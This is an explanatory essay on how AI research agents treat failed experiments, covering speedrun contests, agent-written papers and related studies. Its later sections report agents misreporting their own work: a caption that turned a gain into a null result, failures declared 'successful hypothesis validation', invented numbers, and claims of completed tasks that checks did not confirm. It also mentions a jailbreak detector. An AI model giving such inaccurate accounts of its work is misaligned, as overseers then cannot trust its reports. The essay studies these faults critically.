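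It's less clear that more varied ideas lead to better results. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied 11,000 attempts at machine-learning competitions and found that agents with more varied opening ideas won more medals. Stronger language models also produced more varied ideas, so the extra medals could have come from the models' ability. To check, the researchers told agents to propose similar ideas on 22 of the tasks. The share of attempts that won medals fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent design and 8.4 for another.

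About half of that fall came from two competitions in which the agents kept trying to use the same model and running out of time. Variety helped there by giving the agents a different idea that they could carry out. This benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues also expect.

Later evidence is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark with the same name as Zou and colleagues' benchmark, linked more varied exploration to better results on five tasks. Zou and colleagues found no link between the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and its final score (a correlation of 0.01). Runs that moved further from the starting program did slightly better, and so did runs that kept to a few directions. Both correlations were weak (0.12 and 0.14 in size), but they suggest that an agent gains more from following an unfamiliar idea a long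 way than from trying many ideas close to the starting program.

### Remedies nobody has tested

Safdar and Saadeldin propose several changes to the loop. They offer them as hypotheses and tested none of them.

An agent could instead keep a few rival designs, or forks, and divide its experiments among them. The closest thing to a test of this is an agent that Zou and colleagues built, which behaves like autoresearch until its score stalls and then develops several of its best earlier versions in turn. It averaged 0.208 on 18 tasks, compared with 0.192 for autoresearch. The team designed it after seeing how the other agents did on those tasks, so the margin may shrink on new ones.

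Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, let nine agents organize themselves into teams that pursued different directions. On Karpathy's task, the teams needed 34 experiments to reach a score that autoresearch reached in 65. Starting from a model the teams had already improved, the teams found seven more improvements, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. But the teams also criticized proposals before running them, kept lists of dead ends, and retested small gains on a second seed, any of which could explain the difference.

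Forks don't by themselves solve the problem of two changes that help only when combined. If every fork reverts each change that lowers its score, all of them will discard A and then B, as the single loop does. One fork has to keep a change that lowered its score for at least one more experiment. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a milder alternative, a search that keeps failed branches as evidence for later proposals. The search's best versions often appeared in the middle of a run or later, and one came only after several failed designs had shown where the difficulty was.

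A second proposal is a quota that requires every tenth experiment, say, to try a mechanism the agent hasn't used before, however unlikely the agent thinks it is to work. The 29 experiments in the CIFAR-10 plateau gained 0.034 points each on average, so a bold idea that would add one point is as good a use of an experiment if it has a 1 in 29 chance of working. The agent may be a poor judge of what counts as bold, though. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that an agent told to keep making its ideas bolder produced ideas that were much more alike. The ideas were more varied when a person chose the problem and the AI supplied the solution, which suggests that people should fill at least some of the quota.

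The third proposal is to label each finding with the data and model size used to test it, and to retest the most important findings when either changes. This looks like the safest of the three, given the effects of Mixup and label smoothing on CIFAR-100. Safdar and Saadeldin would recheck only the changes the agent kept, but a change that failed on the small model can succeed on the large one. The agent had kept 23 changes and discarded 40 by the end of its work on CIFAR-10. At the project's median of 2.5 hours a run, rechecking all 63 would take about 160 hours, or 7% of the computing the project used. The larger model would take longer to train, so both figures would be higher in practice.

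## How 18 models treated negative results in a training contest

The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed never returned to a version it had discarded. In a larger experiment, the agents that went back to their failures got the best results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports 153 runs in which 18 AI models tried, without internet access, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training tools, gave each run eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, and the longest run lasted more than eight days.

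The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan set up. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters until its validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28. On the optimizer track they may change only the optimizer, the rule for turning errors into weight updates, and related settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The score is the number of updates, or steps. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* notes that a method needing fewer steps wins even if each step takes longer.

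The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps under Prime Intellect's rules. The best human claim was 2,600, though the contest had not yet accepted it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. These are some of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Best record (steps) | Record after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
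| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 3,010 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 3,045 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2,974 | 3,135 | 713 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,042 | 3,160 | 963 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 3,120 | 3,160 | 399 | 2.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 3,232 | 3,240 | 489 | 3.7 |

Prime Intellect attributes the models' ranking to how they ran their experiments and what they concluded from the noisy results. It says ideas don't explain the ranking, because almost every model found the same winning ones and none found a fundamentally new method. The number of experiments doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most and finished well behind Opus 5, which ran fewer than a third as many.

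### The looser experiment in May

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a less controlled trial that preceded the contest. For two weeks in the spring, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on the same track with internet access, and together they made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. They did this partly by building on human records as people published them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

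The May agents dropped at least one idea that they later used. When they tried a new optimizer, they often didn't retune settings such as the learning rate, which had been chosen for the old one. Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to drop some good directions too early, such as Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimizers that use statistics from past updates to rescale new ones. By the end of the two weeks, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network. The agents had by then restarted with newer human records to work from, so they probably returned to SOAP because of people's work.

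Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, although much of a run's improvement can come at that point. Claude Code stopped work altogether. Nearly two days into its first session, after a series of small changes had failed, it wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" and soon halted to wait for instructions. Its best recipe before the agents exchanged notes took 3,100 steps. Later sessions, which started from its earlier work and drew on new human records, cut that by 170 steps.

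In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), the Prime Intellect engineer who ran the experiments, said that May's trial lacked the structure of a real benchmark, which needs several runs per model under the same conditions. August's contest met that requirement, and its harness (the software that lets a model run commands and keeps it working) applied a stricter test for records. The August agents also had no internet access, partly because the company thought the May agents had concentrated too much on other people's submissions.

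### Bugs that looked like bad ideas

In the August runs, weaker models gave up whole families of ideas after one seed and treated crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, which rescales each row of a weight update to a similar size, after making a mistake in the scaling. In May, NorMuon, a method that uses row normalization, had given Claude Code a modest gain.

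More seeds would not have saved row normalization, because every run would have used the same broken code. A fresh implementation might have saved it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write up to 17 separate programs for each of a set of ideas for classifying data in tables. Among programs that the same model judged faithful to the idea in a separate blind review, accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point. But between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same on all three seeds, so repeating one of them would have suggested that there was no noise. The researchers calculate that it is usually better to write another program than to run the same one on a second seed, unless writing it takes roughly ten times the resources of running it.

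A crash normally leaves an error message, but some agents write programs that suppress it. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes an agent predicting rainfall that used an outdated option in its first program. The program caught the resulting error and continued without reporting it. The agent then wrote nearly the same program 72 more times, and only 2 of its 74 attempts produced a valid score. When the researchers added a component that recorded the error and banned the option, 31 of 39 attempts were valid, and the agent found a much better solution. An agent that read only the first set of scores would have learned almost nothing about the methods it thought it was testing.

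Agents also draw general conclusions from crashes. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes one that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The method was building a large matrix it didn't need, and once that was removed, it ran and improved the results significantly. Most such faults seem easy to repair, and a crash that takes a few minutes to fix is a very poor reason to drop an idea. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports a 27-day campaign in which a language model tried to fix 64 failed experiments and got 52 running at the first attempt. Those 52 may not all be sound tests, because a program that runs can still be wrong, as Grok 4.5's scaling mistakes show.

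Kimi K3 handled a similar failure much better. Its version of SOAP finished with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the ordinary optimizer. Kimi K3 took this as a sign of a bug and tested the same code on a small artificial problem with a known answer. After 400 steps, SOAP had removed only 21% of the initial error, while the simplest method had removed more than 99%. Kimi K3 then found that SOAP's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would have reduced the error, because the code was mixing statistics from two coordinate systems. After it fixed this, the loss fell to 3.57.

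That was still far worse than 3.31, so Kimi K3 rejected SOAP. The score after the repair was a much better reason to reject it than the first score. But it is evidence only against the version Kimi K3 tried, and the best recipes in May had used SOAP on only part of the network.

Agents sometimes drop an idea without testing it. DeepSeek V4 Pro simulated several versions of another optimizer, PSGD, on an ordinary processor. One version failed with a numerical error, the last two never ran, and the model moved on without training a network with any of them. This may well have been sensible, since it saved hours of expensive computing. But listing PSGD as a failed idea would mislead later readers.

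### How the noise hid small gains

To set a record, an agent had to run its recipe on eight seeds it couldn't change. The claim counted if the average loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 under the target. Prime Intellect says this margin makes the odds of passing by luck alone about one in a thousand. The rest of this passage uses the margin and the odds to estimate roughly how noisy a single run was, a calculation the company did not publish.

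In a normal distribution, one in a thousand corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. The average of eight runs therefore has a standard deviation of 0.00141/3.09, or about 0.00046, and a single run has one √8 times as large, or about 0.0013. (The company told the agents a figure that was slightly too large, so the true spread may be a little smaller.)

Suppose a new recipe really does lower the loss by 0.001. An agent that runs the old and new recipes on *n* different seeds each will see the better one score worse with probability

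Φ( −0.001 / (0.0013 × √(2/*n*)) )

where Φ(*x*) is again the share of the normal distribution below *x*. With one seed each, this happens 29% of the time. With three it happens 17% of the time, and with eight, 6%.

A single comparison is even weaker evidence about a family of ideas. A one-seed test makes a variant look worse half the time if every variant in the family is useless, and about 40% of the time if half the variants lower the loss by 0.001. An agent that gave the family a 20% chance of being good in this way should lower that to about 17% after one bad result. Weaker models instead stopped working on the family.

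The models also discarded small gains that could not set a record alone. If a recipe scores exactly 3.28 on average, a change that improves it by 0.001 makes it meet the target, but its eight-run average passes the test only about 19% of the time. With two such changes it passes 90% of the time, and with three almost always, provided the gains add up. An agent that requires each change to set a record will therefore reject most of the changes that could set one together.

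Running every experiment on eight seeds would leave time for only an eighth as many ideas. Fable 5's 811 experiments took about 15 minutes each. The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

Suppose an agent knows the old recipe's average well, and drops a new recipe after one run only if it scores more than 0.0013 worse. Otherwise it runs two more seeds and goes by the average of the three. It will wrongly drop a recipe that is better by 0.001 about 11% of the time, compared with 22% with a single run. It also wastes little time on bad recipes, since one that is truly worse by 0.003 gets only 1.2 runs on average. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) follows a similar rule. It first measures how much a fixed baseline varies between seeds, then adds a second seed only if the first is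 inconclusive.

### Comparing two recipes on one seed

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results, because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can change from run to run, and computers round after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,000.4 down both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

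Prime Intellect deliberately told the agents nothing about this. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the company's figure, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, they also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss, though much less than changing the seed did.

Several models redesigned their tests around this discovery. If two recipes start with the same weights and see the data in the same order, some of the good or bad luck should affect both and cancel out when the agent subtracts one score from the other. How much cancels depends on the correlation ρ between the two recipes' scores across seeds. The standard deviation of the difference on one shared seed is 0.0013 × √(2(1 − ρ)). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual formula for the number of shared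 seeds that a comparison needs, which for 80% power and a 5% threshold is

*n* ≈ (2.80 × *s*/Δ)²

where *s* is that standard deviation and Δ is the smallest gain worth finding. For a gain of 0.001:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the better recipe looks worse on one shared seed | Shared seeds needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 3 |

(The formula is too optimistic when it gives only a few seeds, so three is a minimum.)

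If two recipes' results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.9, an agent can compare the recipes more precisely by running each once on that seed than by running each on eight separate seeds. But rerunning one recipe on one seed shows only how much noise the hardware adds, not how correlated two different recipes are. Changing the optimizer disturbs training far more than a rounding error does, and after a large enough disturbance the shared seed may no longer help.

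Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that using the same seed for two runs may not remove much of the noise from a comparison. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 between runs when both the starting weights and the data order varied. The standard deviation was 0.0076 with the data order fixed and 0.0072 with the starting weights fixed. These estimates are rough, since each comes from five runs, but fixing either source of randomness removed little of the spread. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) studied a program that learned to choose investments, and found that repeated runs on a single seed covered about 70% of the range of results from 100 different seeds. Comparing two versions of that program on one shared seed would therefore have been of little use.

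Before relying on the method, an agent can run both recipes on several shared seeds and check whether the differences vary less than they would on separate seeds. Small changes to a setting will probably pass this check more often than a new optimizer will, so the method works best on the small gains that are hardest to detect without it.

### Going back to old failures

The stronger models assumed that a negative result applied only to the recipe they had tested it on. When the recipe changed, they retested some of the ideas that had failed. Opus 5 returned to β₂, a setting that controls how far back the optimizer averages past updates, and set a record by retuning it under a new recipe. One late retest by Fable 5 was worth 31 steps.

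When Fable 5 could no longer find gains by changing one thing at a time, it started testing pairs of changes that had each made the score worse. Some of these pairs improved the score. A loop that discards each change that fails on its own would normally miss them. Fable 5 had a record of which changes had failed and by how much, so it could choose promising pairs without trying every one.

The same models also retested changes that had worked. After adding a change, they removed the other components one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization had made them useless. The May agents rarely did this on their own, and a thorough round of removing and retuning components improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps.

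### How far the result reaches

Prime Intellect did not vary how the models treated negative results, so its contest can't show that this caused the differences in their records. The models that measured the noise and retested ideas that had failed may have been better at programming or had more knowledge. The models also finished training at different dates, and one whose training data covered this year's optimizers would have more reason to retry them after a bad first result.

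The records are also noisy. Two runs of the same model in the same harness ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. That is more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point, but much less than the 230 between Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, so the experiment can distinguish the top of the ranking from the bottom but not neighbouring models. The company usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after a day, and continued the best, which gave models with more attempts an advantage. If 54 steps is the average gap and the results are normally distributed, the best of three runs will beat a model's average by about 40 steps, and the best of ten by about 74.

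Choosing after one day may also have removed runs that started slowly. Opus 4.8 was tenth after 24 hours and finished fifth. In a later contest, described in Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, OpenAI's Astra led from early on until Fable overtook it near the end.

The models used different harnesses, but this probably mattered less. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three of the models in two harnesses each and found that the choice of harness had little effect on the models' records compared with the noise. Kimi K3's results in two harnesses differed by 44 steps, within the usual gap between two runs in the same harness. The paper, *Prime Agent*, is about Prime Intellect's own harness, and some of its authors work for the company.

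The contest is a single task that gives a clear score in about 15 minutes, so retesting an old failure takes little time. Retesting would be much harder to justify if each test took a month. It is also uncertain whether the gains carry over to larger models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that Muon, an optimizer the speedrun helped to develop, has been used in models as large as Kimi K2. But Bakouch noted that people often say other speedrun methods don't work at large scale.

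Prime Intellect could easily test whether the stronger models' habits help. It could add instructions to the rulebook to repair crashes before judging an idea, use three seeds for borderline results, and retest old failures when the recipe changes. It could then compare a weaker model's runs under the old and new rulebooks. If runs vary as much as they did in August, detecting a 50-step improvement after 24 hours would take about 15 runs with each rulebook. That is 5,760 processor-hours in total, less than half of what the company used in May.

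## Papers written by agents after their hypotheses failed

The speedrun gave agents a score about 15 minutes after each change, so they could check their conclusions quickly. Most research questions have no such score, so when an idea fails, the researcher has to judge whether the idea, the test or the question was at fault. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents make this judgment.

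The test used the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference, with six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, rented graphics processors and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale and rejected both.

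| | Personality question | Alarm question | Alarm question again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Early exploration | Settled on a method after 5 hours, with 42 planned | Dropped six approaches in 14 hours | Spent most of its credit trying hypotheses |
| Credit used | Just over a third | About 40% | All of it, in just over two days |
| Authors' score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) | Not scored |

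Before the study, 12 of its coauthors estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, and their median answer was 30%. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed almost no technical help. Kirgis and colleagues describe five other failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, didn't return to the start after dead ends, managed time and money badly, and drifted away from their instructions.

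### Six approaches in 14 hours

For one question, the agent had to design an alarm that detects when TabPFN and similar models become less accurate. These models predict a missing column of a table from some labelled rows, and their accuracy can fall without warning when new rows differ from the labelled ones. The alarm had to use the model's internal workings and need no labels for the new rows.

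The agent gave up on all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

Part of that argument is right. If the new rows look just like the old ones and only the correct answers have changed, unlabelled rows contain no trace of the change, so no alarm can detect it from them. This follows from the definition of the problem and doesn't depend on experiments. The other claim, that a model's internal signals can't improve on methods that ignore them, rested on the handful of signals the agent had tried. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", though he wrote that in his own experience those particular signals don't work. The individual null results were therefore probably correct, but the agent generalized too far from them.

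The update rule from the first section shows roughly how much six failures should count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that internal signals are useful, and that if they are, one signal in five works. Six independent null results from good tests (power 0.8, 90% likely to be sound) lower the 50% to about 29%, while six from poor tests (power 0.2, 70% likely to be sound) lower it only to about 47%. The agent's tests were probably closer to the poor kind, since it relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. The alarm it finally recommended, which ignored the model's internals, had a ranking score of 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is guessing).

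The agent had spent a little over two hours on each of the six approaches. In the remaining time, it could have spent more than 17 further hours on each, or tried about 45 new ones at the same pace.

Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this. After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, they didn't let the agent start writing in the first 48 hours unless a second copy of the model judged that the agent had explored enough. The agent still settled on its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own plan.

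### A null result repeated on larger models

The other question was whether a language model's personality traits can be treated as directions in its weights. Researchers can train a model further on cheerful text, for example, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction that might make the model more or less cheerful and combine with other directions.

The agent planned to compare three methods. After the first gave some basic positive results, the agent dropped the other two without testing them. It hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but an early test found no such effect, so it gave up that claim. It then used its computing to show that the null result also held for Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and for a Llama model.

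David Africa, one of the original authors, thought the training texts were largely to blame. There were few of them, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with a model. The agent was looking for behaviours that included emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely, and Africa noted that this is hard to produce even deliberately. If the texts were at fault, running more models added little, just as Palmer would not have found stomach bacteria by examining more samples with the same stain.

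A better use of the time would have been to train one model on examples already known to cause the misbehaviour and check that the agent's tests detected it. Still, Africa found one null result interesting. Training a model to copy only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it give harmful answers, and he said this went against expectation.

The agent's remaining positive claim was that directions in the weights control personality better than directions added to the model's activations. Late in the project, it gave the activation method an equal training budget, and the advantage disappeared. If it had run a version of that comparison early, it would have had several days to find another subject.

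### Fifteen rejections and more caveats

The agents dropped hypotheses quickly but kept revising their papers. Each could ask a fresh copy of the model to review its draft as a conference referee would. Over about 15 rounds of revision, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" each time the agent discarded one.

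The reviewers had identified the main problem. The last review of the alarm paper included the objection that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is close to what Nguyen wrote. But this appeared among many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Both agents also emphasized that an outside AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, though the other reviewers were far more critical.

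Neither agent returned to its original question with a new approach, although each could have started a new copy of the model with no record of the earlier failures. After the first deadline, the team gave them 24 more hours. The agent working on personality used nine of those hours to test a new method, which failed. The agent working on the alarm kept revising its paper and finished with 59% of its credit unspent.

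The agents dropped hypotheses after one quick experiment but kept going with papers after a long series of bad reviews. If anything, they should have required more evidence to drop a hypothesis and less to drop a paper, because each hypothesis had been tested only once, on weak data, while the reviews kept raising the same objections.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this. The agents had to submit a paper and could not answer that they had found nothing worth publishing, so a negative result was the obvious way to finish. The agents reported their failures honestly. The researchers found no sign that they had hidden experiments or misrepresented data, and five times the main agent caught a copy of itself misreporting a result.

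The evidence comes from only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, but also that some members are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. The study has no human comparison. The original authors had months, and nobody knows what they would have written in six days. However, the agents left credit unspent, which suggests that the limits weren't what held them back.

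### A negative result that passed peer review

A negative result by an earlier agent got much better reviews, although its test was worse. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025) submitted three papers written by their system to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for negative and unexpected results at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand with the organizers.

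People chose three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each, so the acceptance doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper.

*Compositional Regularization* (2025) is about whether a penalty during training can help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained a small network with 64 hidden units, of a type called an LSTM that reads its input one symbol at a time, to work out sums such as 3+4 and 7*2. It used 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing, trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), and averaged over three or four seeds. It added to the usual error

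λ × the average of ‖*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ‖²

where *h*ₜ is the network's internal state at symbol *t* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stronger penalties didn't improve accuracy on the test expressions and sometimes reduced it. The paper concludes that such regularization may not be enough to help networks generalize in this way.

Oddly, the code applies the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol, rather than to the LSTM's hidden states, where a reader would expect it. For 3+4, it therefore pulls the embeddings of "3" and "4" towards that of "+", and so towards each other. This makes digits harder to tell apart, and the penalty is smallest when all symbols have the same embedding. A critic who annotated a copy of the paper made a similar point about the penalty described in the text, which a network could satisfy perfectly with a state that never changes.

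A worse problem was that test expressions also appeared in the training set, although the paper says they did not. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with two operators and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The real overlap was probably almost complete. The code combines two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, which allows only 81 × 2 = 162 expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training expressions miss any particular one is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The 57% seems to come from counting repeated expressions once, since 200 random draws from 162 expressions contain about 115 different ones, which is 57% of 200.

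The experiment therefore measured how well a small network had learned sums it had already seen. A penalty meant to help with unfamiliar combinations had almost no chance to show a benefit, even if the idea was good. As in the octreotide trial, the null result should hardly change anyone's belief in the idea.

The system had originally proposed much better tests, including SCAN and COGS (two standard datasets for this kind of generalization), translation, and a comparison with rival methods. The finished paper covers only arithmetic.

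The system also reported a positive result as a null result. It added attention to the network and wrote that accuracy stayed about the same, although accuracy had risen from about 85% to 100%. When Yamada and colleagues reran both versions with the numbers 10 to 19, the version with attention scored 56% and the one without it scored 0%. They suspected that the system had written the figure's caption to fit the paper's conclusion. The prompt that produced the idea included the workshop's theme, which may have given the system a reason to expect disappointing results.

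The workshop's reviewers praised the paper's analysis of its negative result. They noticed its narrow scope and asked for tests on other kinds of network and other tasks, but they missed the overlap, which the team found only when it examined the code. Automated reviewers can miss even more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers that agents had made up without running any experiments.

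### Finding out why an idea failed

A failed hypothesis can also lead to a better question. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take a research idea from conception to publication with minimal human help. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation.

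The fourth was about detecting jailbreaks by asking a model the same thing several times. The measure, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers that all mean the same give *H* = 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The team expected a jailbreak to create a conflict inside the model and so produce inconsistent answers, which would raise *H*.

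After the first experiments failed, the system switched from testing whether the measure worked to investigating why it didn't. It found that well-trained models often refuse harmful requests in nearly identical words. Because the answers agree, *H* is low and the detector classifies the prompt as safe, so better safety training makes the detector worse.

This explanation is more useful than a null result alone because it identifies when the method should fail. A researcher could test it on a model that refuses in more varied ways. In the TabPFN study, the agent also wrote a negative paper after a failure, but it gave no comparable reason to expect untried signals to fail.

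Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI as the main author, accepted the paper as a borderline case, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions. The paper also passed a code audit, a check that might have exposed the overlap in the arithmetic data. The team describes the project as 95% autonomous, but people chose the idea, adjusted prompts during the work and toned down claims in the draft. That last step may have been an important part of the other 5%.

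This was also the easiest of the four ideas to carry out, because it needed no model training. The other three ran into problems that make null results hard to interpret. When a training loop timed out, one agent replaced a planner that searched possible future moves with a much simpler standard method. A failure of the simpler method would have shown nothing about the planner. In another project, the agent abandoned the main idea because of a single mistake in a baseline.

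The agents also made the opposite mistake of reporting success when an experiment had plainly failed. They described an error of exactly zero, or results based on a placeholder reward, as "successful hypothesis validation". In one case the baseline performed 95% below its published level, and the agent still tested its hypothesis against that baseline. A comparison with a baseline that broken is worthless, whichever method scores higher.

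### How often agents' studies are too weak

How common such weak tests are is harder to say. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe studies by agents as widely underpowered, with single seeds, no estimate of variation and no explicit null hypothesis (a statement of what the data should look like if the idea is wrong). They don't give a rate for any of these faults. Their counts are of what the developers of 24 systems disclosed:

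| Disclosed or released | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 |
| How results were selected | 16 |
| Seeds or logs of the runs | 9 |

The last row matters most for null results, because without the seeds or logs a reader can't easily tell whether a failed method was unlucky, badly tuned or never ran properly. The counts come from the systems' public materials, so they don't show how often a particular study used only one seed. The second row is less reliable than the others, because a second person who classified ten of the systems agreed with the first on only 60% of the judgements about selection, compared with 90% for released materials.

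Ding and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power and naming the main comparison before the experiment, and listing every test attempted. To find the cause of a failure, they favour rerunning the experiment with one thing changed. In a study they cite, a language model asked to pick out the faulty step from a log did hardly better than chance. For the arithmetic paper, rerunning with one change would have meant removing the training expressions from the test set, which takes a few lines of code.

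Some studies have counted false successes. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed none of them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that when outside researchers evaluated the first version of The AI Scientist, coding errors stopped five of its 12 proposed experiments, and four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers.

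### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to see whether Opus 4.8 or its software had caused the failures. The new agent registered its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative finding and used a dataset with a real change in it, which the first agent had done only at the end. But its experiments were also too small. It used up its credit with nearly 100 hours left, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money had gone. The first agent stopped exploring too early, but telling agents to explore for longer probably won't solve the problem, because the second explored until it could no longer afford a good test. Agents also need to set aside enough of the budget to test their best idea properly.

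Kirgis and colleagues also asked the newer Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around the agent, using logs from the pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single run, the same mistake the agents had made with their hypotheses. The researchers plan to repeat the study with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers, though Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

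Fable 5 and Opus 5 went back to failed ideas in the speedrun, which gives some reason to expect better results. On an open-ended question, though, an agent must also decide what a fair second attempt would be. The planned study could test this directly by requiring some agents to retest each dropped hypothesis once before they start writing, using either better data or data with a known effect planted in it.

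## Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis and its list of failed ideas

Neither of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied went back to its original question with a new approach. In August 2026 a group of agents at Anthropic did go back to one of its failures. The company had asked its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. Claude failed hundreds of times, but one failure led to a theorem that was a large advance on a weaker question. In November a mathematician at the company, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself.

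### The hypothesis and the weaker question

The zeta function starts as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers *s*, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The points where the function equals zero describe how the prime numbers deviate from their average distribution. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, all of them have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part of these remaining zeros is always exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line, called the critical line. A zero off the line would have a partner at the same height on the other side.

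The weaker question is what share of the zeros mathematicians can prove to be on the line. The best proven share was 41.6% until August, when Anthropic announced that Claude had raised it to 67.2%. When the employee running the work asked whether the paper proved or disproved the hypothesis, Claude answered that it did neither, and that such a theorem is not evidence either way.

### 650 ideas and a list of 106

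The employee, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician. In a first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The session produced a list of 106 "survivors", ideas that had passed a test meant to eliminate them, each with an honest paragraph on what it amounted to.

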